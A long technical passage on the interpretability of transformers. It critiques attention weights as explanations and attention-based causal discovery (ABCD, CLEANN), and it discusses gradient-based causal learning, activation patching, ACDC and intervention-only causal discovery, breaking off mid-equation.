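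The mixing of words that causes so much trouble in an LSTM also happens in transformers. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each vector in BERT. The word at a vector's own position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed the most to 30% of the vectors. A linear map could still recover the original word from 93% of last-layer vectors. In a heatmap of a late layer, the word labelling a position can therefore usually be recovered from its vector, but attention to that position also brings in information from many other words.

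Results about attention also depend on the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* points out that random attention weights barely affect text classification, whereas equal weights make translation much worse. Pruthi and colleagues also found that equal weights hurt translation. Their recurrent English-to-German model had a BLEU score, which measures similarity to a human translation, of 24.4 with ordinary attention and 18.5 with equal weights. But when they trained a model to reduce its attention to the matching English words from 20.6% to 7.0%, it still scored 23.7. So attention can be necessary for a task without showing which words the model used.

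A token's key and value are both computed from the same residual vector, so that vector is a common cause of the attention weight and the value it multiplies. If a head attends strongly to "not" in negative reviews, its attention weight on "not" will correlate with negative predictions across a dataset, but that could be because the residual vector at "not" also affects the output through other heads. Measuring what the weight itself contributes requires changing it while keeping the values fixed.

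### Attention sinks

Language models often give a large share of their attention to tokens with little relevant content, such as the first token of a prompt or a punctuation mark. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Part of the usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token has useful information. The head can then put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

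BERT's heads do something similar with the separator token that marks the end of a sentence. Brunner and colleagues found that raw attention peaks at separators in the middle layers and at punctuation marks in layers 10 to 12, but that both peaks disappear in effective attention. Most of that attention was therefore in the null space and had no effect on the heads' outputs. Effective attention can fail to remove a sink, because its weights must sum to 1.

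Removal tests can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero and divides the remaining 0.1 among other tokens. Setting the sink's weight to zero and rescaling the rest, as Serrano and Smith did, would multiply the head's output by 10. The test would therefore rate the sink as very important, although it supplied no information. The sink is important in a sense, because the attention it takes keeps the head's output small on that prompt. But a reader who saw the first word shaded dark on a heatmap would probably think that the word's meaning had influenced the answer.

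A simple improvement is to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector it scales. This corrects for sinks with small value vectors, and for words with long value vectors, where the weight alone can understate the model's reliance on the word. It still does not show whether later layers use the head's output.

### The debate by 2026

The original argument remains unresolved. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged the debate unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either position. This is partly because the two sides often tested different claims. Attention weights can be informative about a text and have a causal effect on a model's output even if their sizes don't measure how much each word affected that output.

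Researchers have meanwhile moved from observing attention to changing it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how intervening on heads became a key method for studying transformers causally. A head's attention pattern can still suggest what the head does, such as copying a name from earlier in the prompt, and researchers can test that hypothesis by altering the head.

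Current attribution methods use attention weights without treating them as the whole explanation. Circuit Tracing, for example, holds a prompt's attention weights fixed and treats each weight as one factor in the strength of a connection between features, along with the first feature's activation and how the head's matrices transform that feature. This avoids the main mistake of a heatmap, but it leaves out how the prompt produced the weights. If a word matters because it changes where a head attends, a graph with fixed attention will miss that influence, as Jain and Wallace's gradients did.

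Direct comparisons of attention with behaviour still give negative results. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted to change a language model's behaviour. The kind that received the most attention had no effect, while the only effective kind received the third-most. The comparison covered just 36 matched cases, and it averaged attention over all the heads in one layer, so it could easily have missed a single head that mattered.

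## Building a causal graph from attention weights

A single attention weight is a poor measure of how much a token affected the output, but the whole matrix of weights might still contain information about how the tokens depend on each other. Since 2022, researchers at Intel Labs have used attention weights to build a separate causal graph for each text, with the text's tokens as nodes.

*CLEAR* (Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues, 2022) presents the first version of the method, which explains film recommendations using a graph built from attention weights. The paper calls this graph "a projection of the model" and does not claim that the recommender has learned a causal graph of the user's choices. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) goes further and argues that, under certain assumptions, attention weights reveal the causal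 structure that generated the text. It calls the method ABCD, for attention-based causal discovery.

### From attention weights to a covariance matrix

For a text of n tokens, an attention head computes Z = AV, where A is the n × n matrix of attention weights and V has one row per token and one column per value dimension. Each column of V therefore contains one number per token, and multiplying it by A gives the matching column of Z.

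A linear structural causal model has the same form. If Gᵢⱼ is the direct effect of variable j on variable i, the model is X = GX + U, which rearranges to

X = (I − G)⁻¹U

Entry (i, j) of (I − G)⁻¹ is the total effect of variable j on variable i, found by multiplying the weights along each directed path from j to i and summing over the paths. ABCD treats a column of V as the exogenous terms U and the matching column of Z as X, so A takes the place of (I − G)⁻¹.

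The covariance matrix of the outputs is A C Aᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix of the tokens' values. ABCD assumes that C is the identity matrix, meaning that every token's value has variance 1 and different tokens' values are uncorrelated, so the outputs' covariance matrix is AAᵀ. The researchers convert this matrix to correlations and use partial correlations to test independence. They then run ICD, which, like FCI, allows for hidden common causes and returns a partial ancestral graph.

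Rohekar and colleagues adapted the method to GPT models in their study of Othello and chess. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention matrix A is lower triangular, as (I − G)⁻¹ is when the variables are in causal order. Because (I − G)⁻¹ also has ones on its diagonal, the researchers divided each row of A by its diagonal entry, giving D⁻¹A, where D is the diagonal of A. They built a separate graph for each head in the last layer, adding the tokens in order and testing only the links between each new token and the earlier ones.

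Dividing a row by a constant only changes the units of one variable, so it doesn't change any correlation. The rescaling therefore lets us read off direct effects but doesn't affect which edges the algorithm keeps.

The equation D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹ has a solution, G = I − A⁻¹D, for every GPT attention matrix, including those of an untrained model with random weights. The match between the two equations is therefore not itself evidence that a head represents causes, and the case for the method has to come from its assumptions.

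### Five assumptions

- The Markov condition holds for the process that generated the text. Each text may have its own causal graph, with hidden causes.
- Faithfulness holds for the same process.
- Each output vector in the last layer identifies one token.
- The tokens' values have the identity matrix as their covariance.
- The last layer's attention is enough. Earlier layers only set the values of the exogenous terms.

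Rohekar and colleagues use these to derive a theorem that the true graph of the text belongs to the equivalence class that a sound algorithm finds from AAᵀ. In their proof, they argue that causal relations among the tokens carry over to the output vectors because each output vector identifies its token.

That step is the weakest in the proof. The dependence between two words concerns how they vary together from text to text, while AAᵀ is meant to describe how two output vectors vary together from one dimension to the next within a single text. Relabelling two random variables one-to-one preserves whether they are independent, but knowing which word a vector stands for does not connect these two kinds of variation. The residual stream can also carry a word's identity past the last attention layer, so the model's final vectors could identify every word regardless of the attention weights.

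The third assumption suits BERT better than GPT. BERT learns by recovering hidden words, so its output at a position should identify the word there. GPT's output at a position predicts the next token, which usually has several plausible values. In a game of random legal moves, no model could identify the next move.

The researchers justify the fourth assumption by the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, but this doesn't imply that two tokens have uncorrelated values. By the last layer, earlier attention has already mixed information between positions, so two value vectors can easily share information. Anyone with the model can check by computing the correlations between the rows of V.

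The fifth assumption makes this problem worse. If layer 3 copies information from token 1 to token 5, the last layer's attention matrix might not show it. The copied information is already part of token 5's value, which the method treats as an independent exogenous term.

### Three tokens

Suppose a GPT head has these attention weights:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
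| From token 1 | 1 | – | – |
| From token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| From token 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Dividing each row by its last entry gives (1), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1). Read as total effects, these numbers give

X₁ = U₁,  X₂ = U₁ + U₂,  X₃ = 0.5U₁ + U₂ + U₃

To find the direct effects, we replace the U terms with earlier X variables. Since U₂ = X₂ − X₁, the model becomes

X₁ := U₁,  X₂ := X₁ + U₂,  X₃ := −0.5X₁ + X₂ + U₃

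Token 1 has a direct effect of 1 on token 2, and token 2 has a direct effect of 1 on token 3, so the path through token 2 contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to token 1's effect on token 3. The total effect is only 0.5, so token 1's direct effect on token 3 must be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, even though token 3's attention weight on token 1 is positive.

These equations wrongly imply that changing X₂ would change X₃. The head computes all its outputs in parallel from V, so replacing its output at token 2 would leave its output at token 3 unchanged. The correct graph of the head has arrows from values to outputs and none between outputs. The structural model can reproduce the outputs' covariances without describing how the head computes the outputs.

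The direct arrow from token 1 to token 3 would disappear if tokens 2 and 3 divided their attention between tokens 1 and 2 in the same ratio. Here token 2 divides it 1 to 1 and token 3 divides it 1 to 2. In terms of queries and keys, the condition for no arrow is

(q₃ − q₂) · (k₁ − k₂) = 0

It is hard to see why this should tell us whether the first word of a text influenced the third.

The arrow also depends on the assumption about values. If the values of tokens 1 and 3 had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same word occurs in both places, the true covariance of outputs 1 and 3 would be 1 instead of 0.5. The two outputs would then be independent given output 2, and a test that used the real values would delete the edge. AAᵀ depends only on the attention weights, so it is the same whether or not the values are correlated.

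### Positive weights and uniform weights

Attention weights are all positive, apart from those the mask sets to zero. Each entry of AAᵀ is a sum of products of these weights, and at least one product is positive because every token attends to the first. Every pair of tokens therefore has a positive covariance. This holds for any head on any text, so two tokens are never exactly independent without conditioning on something. The algorithm can classify them as independent without conditioning only when their correlation falls below its significance threshold.

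This matters most for colliders. In the simplest kind, like the flat battery and the empty tank, the two causes are unconditionally independent. Exact attention weights can never produce that independence, so any such collider in a graph of this sort is a result of the threshold.

Uniform attention provides a second check. If every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens, the three rows are (1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After rescaling, every entry is 1, and the model is

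X₁ := U₁,  X₂ := X₁ + U₂,  X₃ := X₂ + U₃

For a text of any length, the resulting graph is a chain in which each token causes only the next one. The exact partial correlations match this clear, sparse causal structure even though the head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. The chain comes from the mask, which lets each token average over one more position than the token before it.

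The graph is also a chain whenever token j gets attention in proportion to a fixed weight wⱼ, whichever token is attending. The effect of token i−1 on token i is then wᵢ₋₁/wᵢ. In BERT, which has no causal mask, uniform attention makes every correlation equal to 1, so the partial correlations are undefined (0/0).

Attention sinks cause a different error because the method does not use the value vectors. If the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink at the first position and 0.1 to itself, the method assigns the sink a direct effect of 0.9/0.1 = 9, however small the sink's value vector is. If many later tokens attend to the same sink, it will look like a strong common cause of them all.

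### What is the sample size?

Rohekar and colleagues test independence with Fisher's z-transform. For a partial correlation r given a set S of variables, the test statistic is

√(N − |S| − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

At their 1% significance level, the algorithm keeps an edge if the statistic exceeds about 2.58 in absolute value. GeneNetwork's *cond_indep_fisher_z* implements this formula and defines N as the sample size. Quantargo's documentation for an R version defines N as the number of observations used to estimate the correlation matrix. According to Tetrad's *Fisher Z Test*, the variables should also be roughly Gaussian and the sample large enough for the normal approximation.

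One forward pass computes an attention matrix exactly, so the matrix is not an estimate from observations. Neither the 2023 study nor the GPT study states what N is. If N counts texts, it is 1, and the formula takes the square root of a negative number. If N counts tokens, it varies from text to text, and tokens are the variables here, not repeated observations of them. The number of columns in V fits the derivation best, because the derivation treats each column as a separate draw of the exogenous terms. That number is 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. But if N is the number of columns, it would be more natural to estimate the covariance from the 64 columns of Z than to assume that it equals AAᵀ.

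The choice can change the graph. In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 3 have a correlation of 1/3, and a partial correlation of −1/3 given token 2. The other two pairs have correlations of about 0.71, so they stay linked at each of the sample sizes below.

| N | Tokens 1 and 3 alone | Tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 | Resulting graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | independent | not tested | token 1 linked to token 2, and a hidden cause shared by tokens 2 and 3 |
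| 59 | dependent | independent | a chain from token 1 through token 2 to token 3 |
| 60 | dependent | dependent | all three pairs linked |

In the first row, token 2 becomes a collider. Token 3 comes too late to affect token 2, so the algorithm has to attribute their link to a hidden common cause. Few real examples will be this close to the threshold, but with an arbitrary N there is no reason to prefer any of the three graphs.

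For the first two tokens of a text, the test amounts to a cutoff on a single attention weight. With N = 64, the algorithm treats the two tokens as independent if the second token's attention weight on the first is below about 25%.

### Explaining film reviews and recommendations

Rohekar and colleagues use their graphs in an algorithm called CLEANN, which looks for the words responsible for a prediction. CLEANN builds the graph for a text, including a node for the prediction. It then picks small sets of tokens that the graph connects to the prediction and reruns the model on the text without each set in turn. It tries sets of one token first, then two, and stops when the prediction changes.

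They compared CLEANN with two baselines on film reviews that a version of BERT had classified as positive or negative. Both baselines build a set of words by following the attention weights. Smart-Attention adds a word only if doing so narrows the gap between the top two predictions, a condition that Pure-Attention lacks. The table gives the average number of tokens in the final set across 25,000 reviews of each length.

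| Method | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-Attention | 5.52 | 8.88 | 12.71 | 13.14 |
| Smart-Attention | 3.62 | 4.63 | 6.03 | 6.41 |
| CLEANN | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.53 |

CLEANN's sets are clearly smaller than the baselines', and every set it returns changes the prediction. But its last step tests each set on the model, and this test would reject a bad set whether the graph was right or wrong. The search order also gives CLEANN an advantage, because it tries every candidate of one size before moving on to larger sets, while the baselines add one word at a time. The researchers could have measured how much the causal graph contributes by running the same search on a random graph, or on sets ranked by attention alone.

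There is some evidence that the graph helps. In the earlier study of recommendations, the attention baseline needed three times as many model runs as CLEAR. The graph therefore seems to narrow the search, although a search that ends with a smaller set will also tend to finish sooner. The gain in set size was less consistent than for reviews. Nisimov and colleagues found smaller sets than the baseline in about half of the viewing sessions and larger ones in 8%. In the 2023 study, which used the same recommender and film ratings, the sets were smaller in about 25% of sessions and larger in about 10%.

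In one negative review, CLEANN picked "bad" and "but", while the baselines picked "bad" with "pizza" or "cinema". The researchers consider "but" a plausible explanation because it reverses the praise before it. That judgement is about what makes sense to a reader and does not show which words BERT used.

These experiments also mix the two targets of causal discovery. The theorem concerns how a reviewer wrote the text or how a viewer chose a series of films, but the test removes items from the input and checks whether the model's output changes. If deleting *Star Wars* from the list changes the recommendation, the recommender responds to *Star Wars*, but we still don't know whether watching it led the viewer to choose the later films.

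### Legal moves in Othello and chess

The GPT study used models that other researchers had trained on real games, about 132,000 for Othello and 2.9 million for chess. The training data contained only lists of moves, not the rules. Rohekar and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 sequences of random legal moves for each game, or 10,000 for chess sequences of up to 15 moves. Because the training games came from players trying to win, a model could not do well on the random sequences by memorizing common openings alone.

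They wanted to know whether a model makes more illegal moves when its attention contains less causal structure. To measure structure, they collected the p-values from all the independence tests behind a graph and defined a confidence score

R = H_ind − H_dep

H_ind is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values above the 1% threshold, and H_dep is the entropy of those below it. The reasoning is that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when variables are independent and bunched near 0 when they are dependent.

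In both games, the share of legal moves rose with R. For Othello, the researchers compared the average R before legal moves with the average before illegal ones, at six sequence lengths from 15 to 30 moves. The difference was positive at every length and statistically significant at 15, 17, 20 and 22 moves. When they computed R only from tests of two tokens without conditioning on any others, the difference was significant only at 20 moves. When they used only tests that conditioned on exactly one other token, it was significant only at 17. The full set of tests therefore contains information about legality that the pairwise correlations do not.

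These four confirmations are not independent, because the shorter sequences are the longer ones cut off earlier. A third factor could also explain the association. An unusual position might make the model's attention less focused and its next move more likely to be illegal, even if the model never used a causal graph.

The reasoning behind R has the same problem as the sample size. P-values are uniformly distributed under independence because of random sampling error, and an attention matrix has none. An exact independence gives a p-value of 1, so a matrix with many exact independences would have p-values clustered at 1. This would lower H_ind, and therefore the confidence score.

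The head-pruning experiment gives better evidence about the network because it changes the network. The Othello model has 8 heads in its last layer, so 1,000 sequences gave 8,000 values of R. The researchers switched off the heads with the lowest R, from the bottom 10% up to the bottom 90%, then did the same starting from the highest. The model made more legal moves without its low-scoring heads than without its high-scoring ones. R therefore identifies heads that matter for legal play, though the experiment does not test any individual arrow in the graph. R may identify these heads for a simpler reason, such as how sharply a head focuses its attention, and ranking the heads by sharpness would have been a useful comparison.

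The main results also do not test arrows against the rules of the game. The researchers illustrate the method with one Othello graph, in which Black's opening move and White's reply are independent. They argue that this is correct because White's reply did not use the disc that Black had just flipped. White could have played that move if Black had never moved. But Black has four possible openings, two that flip one of White's discs and two that flip the other. White has three legal replies to any opening, and none of the three that are legal after the first pair is legal after the second. White's reply in the example would therefore have been illegal after two of the four openings, and the first two moves are strongly dependent in random legal games.

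The disagreement comes from two meanings of "cause". The researchers check whether one particular move made another possible, while an independence test concerns how moves vary across games. With random games, the second question has an exact answer, which a computer could find without a transformer by changing an early move and listing the legal moves that follow. That answer would be a proper standard for checking the method.

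Other work on Othello gives more direct evidence about what the network computes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu) reports that an Othello model represents the opponent's pieces linearly and that this representation causally steers its moves. In *Causal Discovery and Inference Through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer on data from known structural causal models. They decoded the causal model from the transformer's residual stream, and altering it there changed the output in predictable ways. This result supports the idea that a network can learn to represent causes by predicting tokens, but it does not support using AAᵀ to find them.

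### Reading causes from gradients

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, also use a trained transformer to infer the causal structure of its training data, but they build the graph from gradients. Their data are time series, such as repeated readings from many sensors. The transformer learns to predict all the variables at time t from their values over the previous L steps, and the aim is to find which past values directly affect each variable.

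They measure how strongly the predicted distribution of a variable Y responds to one past value xⱼ:

Hⱼ = E[(∂ log p(Y | past) / ∂xⱼ)²]

If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, this is proportional to the average squared slope of the prediction. Suppose Y := 0.5A + noise, where A is a value from the previous step. Another past value, B, correlates with A but has no effect on Y. The slope is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so only A counts as a cause.

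Their theorem states that xⱼ is a direct cause of Y exactly when Hⱼ is greater than zero. It rests on four main assumptions:

- Any unobserved influences on Y are independent of the other past values, given Y's recorded causes.
- Variables do not affect each other within the same time step.
- The window of L steps includes every direct cause.
- The data are faithful to the true graph.

The proof has two parts. If xⱼ is not a direct cause of Y, the first assumption implies that it carries no further information about Y once we know the recorded causes, so the slope is zero. Conversely, if the slope is zero everywhere, Y is independent of xⱼ given all the other past values, and faithfulness then rules out an arrow from xⱼ to Y. The second part also requires that the past values can vary separately. If one were an exact copy of another, we couldn't change one while holding the other fixed. A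 full record of a network's activations violates this condition, so the theorem doesn't justify applying the method to such a record.

The theorem applies to any model that predicts the distribution accurately, not only to transformers. On three realistic datasets, the transformer scored 0.87 for air quality, 0.70 for traffic and 0.72 for medical data, where guessing scores 0.5. A small network without attention scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87.

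In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the squared slope with layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient. They average the result over the dataset and keep the few highest-scoring candidate causes of each variable. In simulations with known graphs and up to a million time steps, the method usually recovered the true causes at least as well as established methods. Its advantage was largest for long delays, nonlinear effects and systems whose structure changed over time. Simpler methods needed less data when the relationships were linear.

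They also tried reading the graph from attention weights. The weights were a poor guide to the true structure in transformers with four layers, but much more accurate in transformers with one. This casts doubt on ABCD, which takes its graph from the last layer of a deep network. Gradients pass through every layer, including the values and the residual stream, which ABCD leaves out. Gradient graphs also combine many observations of the same variables, while ABCD must build its graph from a single text.

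Hidden common causes remain a problem. The transformer's graphs got worse as the researchers added unobserved variables to the simulations. The results improved considerably when the researchers used the transformer's graph as the starting point for an algorithm that allows for hidden causes.

When Wang and colleagues shifted each input by one standard deviation, the change in the prediction closely matched the gradient-based score, so the scores describe what the model responds to. But they can still be wrong about what causes what in the data. If B helps to predict Y only because the two share a hidden cause, the slope for B will be above zero even though B has no effect on Y.

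The method does not carry over easily to language. Tokens are discrete, so the gradient with respect to a word is undefined, although one can take the gradient with respect to the word's embedding. The third word of one text is also not the same variable as the third word of another, whereas a sensor remains the same variable from one hour to the next. The hidden causes behind ordinary prose may also violate the first assumption.

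## Replacing assumptions with interventions

Observational data often cannot show which of two activations a later component reads, because one determines the other. Anyone with a copy of the model can find out by overwriting one activation during a forward pass and letting the model finish its computation. Such experiments remove much of the need for the three assumptions of causal discovery, but they require other assumptions.

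### Setting a variable in a deterministic model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines a causal model without probabilities. Each variable has a function that computes its value from the others. Y is a parent of X if, at some setting of all the other variables, changing Y changes X. Whether there is an arrow from Y to X therefore depends only on the functions, not on how the variables vary over a dataset. A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant.

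An intervention of this kind solves the coin-flip problem that PC could not solve. Suppose X is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, Y copies X, and Z copies either X or Y. Ordinary runs cannot show which one Z copies, but setting Y to 1 on a prompt where X is 0 can.

| Run | X | Y | Z if it copies Y | Z if it copies X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
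| Y set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hidden common causes do not bias this experiment. In the earlier example, A and B both read r, and regressing B on A gave a coefficient of 0.5 although neither affects the other. If an experimenter raises A by 1 and reruns the same prompt, neither r nor B changes. If B instead included a term 0.3A, it would rise by exactly 0.3, whether or not anyone recorded r.

When two causal paths cancel, finding the direct effect requires a second intervention. Suppose Y := 2X + U_Y and Z := 0.5Y − X. Raising X by 1 leaves Z unchanged, so the total effect of X on Z is zero. Raising X by 1 while holding Y fixed lowers Z by 1, which is the direct effect.

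### Patching, ablation and circuit discovery

In activation patching, the new value comes from another prompt. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses subject–verb agreement as an example. A researcher runs the model on "The managers", stores one component's activation, and inserts it into a run on "The manager". If the scores then shift from "is" towards "are", the component affects the choice of verb.

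An ablation instead inserts a value meant to carry no information about the prompt, such as zero or the component's average over many texts. Mueller notes that zero is easier to justify for units whose default value is zero, such as SAE features. Later components respond to the new value, so both methods measure the component's total effect on the output. Interpretability papers often call this an indirect effect, because it is the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the component.

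ACDC, the circuit-discovery algorithm that resembles PC, works backwards from the output and patches one connection at a time. If patching a connection changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes it. A deleted connection keeps carrying the substituted value for the rest of the search.

As in PC, earlier deletions in ACDC affect later tests. But ACDC tests each connection by its effect on the final output, so it can remove a connection through which one component strongly affects another if little of that effect reaches the output.

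Exact cancellation between two paths does not mislead ACDC the way it misleads PC. In the example above, suppose X is 1 higher on the other prompt. Substituting that value only on the connection from X to Y raises Z by 1, and substituting it only on the connection from X to Z lowers Z by 1. Patching the whole of X would leave Z unchanged, because the two effects cancel.

### When either of two causes is enough

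Suppose a component C fires whenever A or B fires, and A and B both fire on the prompt under study. Ablating either one alone leaves C on, because the other still activates it. Someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both switches C off. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that it makes interpretability methods miss some causes.

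| A | B | C as an OR gate | C as an AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on |
| off | on | on | off |
| on | off | on | off |
| off | off | off | off |

Patching in the opposite direction reveals the OR gate. On a prompt where A and B are both off, switching on either one switches on C. But this direction hides an AND gate, because switching on one input does nothing while the other is off. Joshi and colleagues endorse Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's recommendation to patch in both directions.

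When C is an OR gate with inputs A and B, ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests their connections to C. Suppose A and B are both on for the original prompt and off for the other prompt. If ACDC tests A's connection first, it substitutes the "off" value, but C stays on because B is still on. ACDC therefore deletes A's connection, which continues to carry the "off" value. Substituting B's value then switches C off, so ACDC keeps B's connection. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have kept A's connection instead. PC has the same weakness when three layers determine one another.

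Ablating components in pairs would detect this gate. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and MLPs, which is manageable, but detecting an effect with three sufficient causes requires ablating triples, and there are 620,620 of those. Such cases matter in practice because self-repair can also hide a component's contribution from a single ablation.

### Why effects do not always pass along a chain

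A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. This is another cancelling triangle, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly but also protects them by making them duck.

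An effect can also stop partway along a single path. Suppose that changing A moves B only between 0 and 0.5, and that C is a ReLU neuron that outputs zero unless B exceeds 1. Changing A changes B, and setting B above 1 would change C, but changing A never changes C.

Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. For every value B can take, some value of A must produce it, and every path from A to C must pass through B. Individual neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components also feed B, and the residual stream carries A's output past it. A whole residual state can lie on every path from A to C, but it is hard to interpret.

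This creates a problem for circuit discovery, which usually keeps only components that change the final output. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A layer-3 feature in the circuit promoted the next item in a sequence but had no incoming connections, so the circuit did not show how the model computed that feature.

Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the next-token scores. The new circuit ran from layer-0 features for particular numbers, through layer-1 features for sequences of numbers, to layer-2 features for increasing sequences. It also included features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the prompts in the dataset. Tracing the causes of every intermediate step would give a fuller account, but the graph would soon become too large to read.

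### Discovery from interventions alone

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) proves that hard interventions can identify a causal graph even when paths cancel. It replaces faithfulness with a condition on each variable's most immediate children. B is a most immediate child of A if the arrow A → B is the only directed path from A to B. In the cancelling triangle, Y is a most immediate child of X, but Z is not, because X also reaches Z through Y. Fixing Y removes that second path, so Z becomes a most immediate child of X.

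Their condition, intervention-immediacy faithfulness, covers every such case. Let S be any set of variables that the experimenter already holds fixed, and T any set of other variables. The condition concerns the most immediate children of each member of T in the graph with S removed. It requires that intervening on T as well as S change the distribution of every one of those children.

The algorithm has two steps:

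1. Intervene on each variable separately, and draw an arrow from it to every other variable whose distribution changes. Then add an arrow from each variable to everything that it can reach by following arrows.
2. For each arrow from V to W, fix all the other remaining candidate parents of W, then intervene on V as well. Delete the arrow if this second intervention does not change W's distribution.

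In the first step, changing X in the cancelling triangle affects Y but not Z, and changing Y affects Z. The arrow X → Z is still added because a path leads from X through Y to Z. In the second step, changing X while holding Y fixed changes Z, so the arrow stays. This recovers the true graph, which PC failed to find.

By the theorem, this algorithm recovers the graph of n variables with a number of interventions that grows no faster than n², each on up to n − 1 variables. Besides the new condition, the theorem assumes that the graph has no cycles or hidden common causes and that an intervention affects only its targets and their descendants. By a second theorem, a version of the algorithm still works when experimenters can intervene on at most k variables at once, provided that for every pair of variables without an arrow between them, fewer than k others are enough to block all directed paths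 between the two.

Intervening on many variables at once is often unrealistic in other fields, but fixing 100 activations in a transformer is about as easy as fixing one. For the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, the first step would take 156 interventions and the second at most 11,298, each repeated over a set of prompts. The resulting graph would probably contain most of the arrows in the wiring graph, because nearly every component is likely to have at least a small effect on every later one. With 32,768 SAE features in each of 12 layers, there would be about 71 billion possible arrows to test.

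Mazaheri and colleagues call their condition much milder than ordinary faithfulness. In a linear model whose noise terms have variance 1, a version with margin λ requires only that every arrow's weight be at least λ in absolute value. This allows cancellation but excludes weak arrows, so with λ = 0.01, the earlier 63% chance of a violation among 100 random weights still applies. The advantage is that every violation now involves a weak arrow.

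They tested the algorithm on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. When the interventions shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise, the unrestricted version made about four errors per graph. When the shift was only one standard deviation, it did no better than two methods that also use independence tests.

They limited the weights to between −0.1 and 0.1 in what they describe as a stress test for cancellation. The two other methods made 15 to 19 errors, while the new algorithm made four or five with the largest shifts. But a path of two arrows in those graphs has a weight of at most 0.01, so it could cancel only a very weak direct arrow. The comparison mainly shows that large interventions make weak arrows easier to detect.

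### Does the theorem cover deterministic systems?

Neither the condition nor the main theorem includes an assumption about noise, and the algorithm succeeds on a deterministic chain in which Y copies X and Z copies Y. Setting X to 1 changes the distributions of Y and Z, and setting Y to 1 changes the distribution of Z. The second step then fixes Y and deletes the arrow from X to Z, because X no longer affects Z. But the proof that the new condition is weaker than ordinary faithfulness assumes that some variance remains after conditioning, so it does not apply to this chain.

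However, the choice of patch matters. Suppose the experimenter replaces Y with its value from a randomly chosen prompt. Y and Z are each still 1 half the time. Because Z's distribution has not changed, the algorithm misses the arrow from Y to Z. Yet the patch changes Z on about half the prompts, as comparing each prompt's output with and without the patch would show.

The condition fails when C is an OR gate whose inputs, A and B, are on for every prompt. C is a most immediate child of both, but switching off either one leaves C unchanged. The first step therefore finds no arrows into C, and the second step can't add them because it only deletes arrows. If A and B are instead independent coin flips, switching off A lowers the share of prompts on which C fires from 3/4 to 1/2, and the algorithm finds both arrows. Like ordinary faithfulness, the new condition can hold for one set of prompts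 and fail for another.

Whether an experiment reveals an arrow also depends on the value the experimenter inserts, since Mazaheri and colleagues allow only one hard intervention per variable. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, an arrow exists if any setting of the other variables reveals it. One successful experiment can therefore prove that an arrow exists, but a failed one shows only that nothing changed at the values tested.

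### States that no prompt produces

When X determines Y, setting Y to 1 while X is 0 creates a combination that never occurs on an ordinary run. If some prompts did produce it, observation could have shown whether Z copies X or Y. An experimenter who wants to separate variables that always change together therefore has to put the model in an unnatural state.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching some of a vector's coordinates will eventually produce a vector outside the natural range, unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

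They also measured this effect for three common ways of altering activations, including replacing them with SAE reconstructions. In each case, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other. Some experiments make much larger changes, and Grant and colleagues cite one that multiplied features by up to 15.

An unnatural state does no harm if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. Otherwise, the experiment may reveal a mechanism that ordinary runs never use. In one example, a model's decision depends on the sign of

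y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

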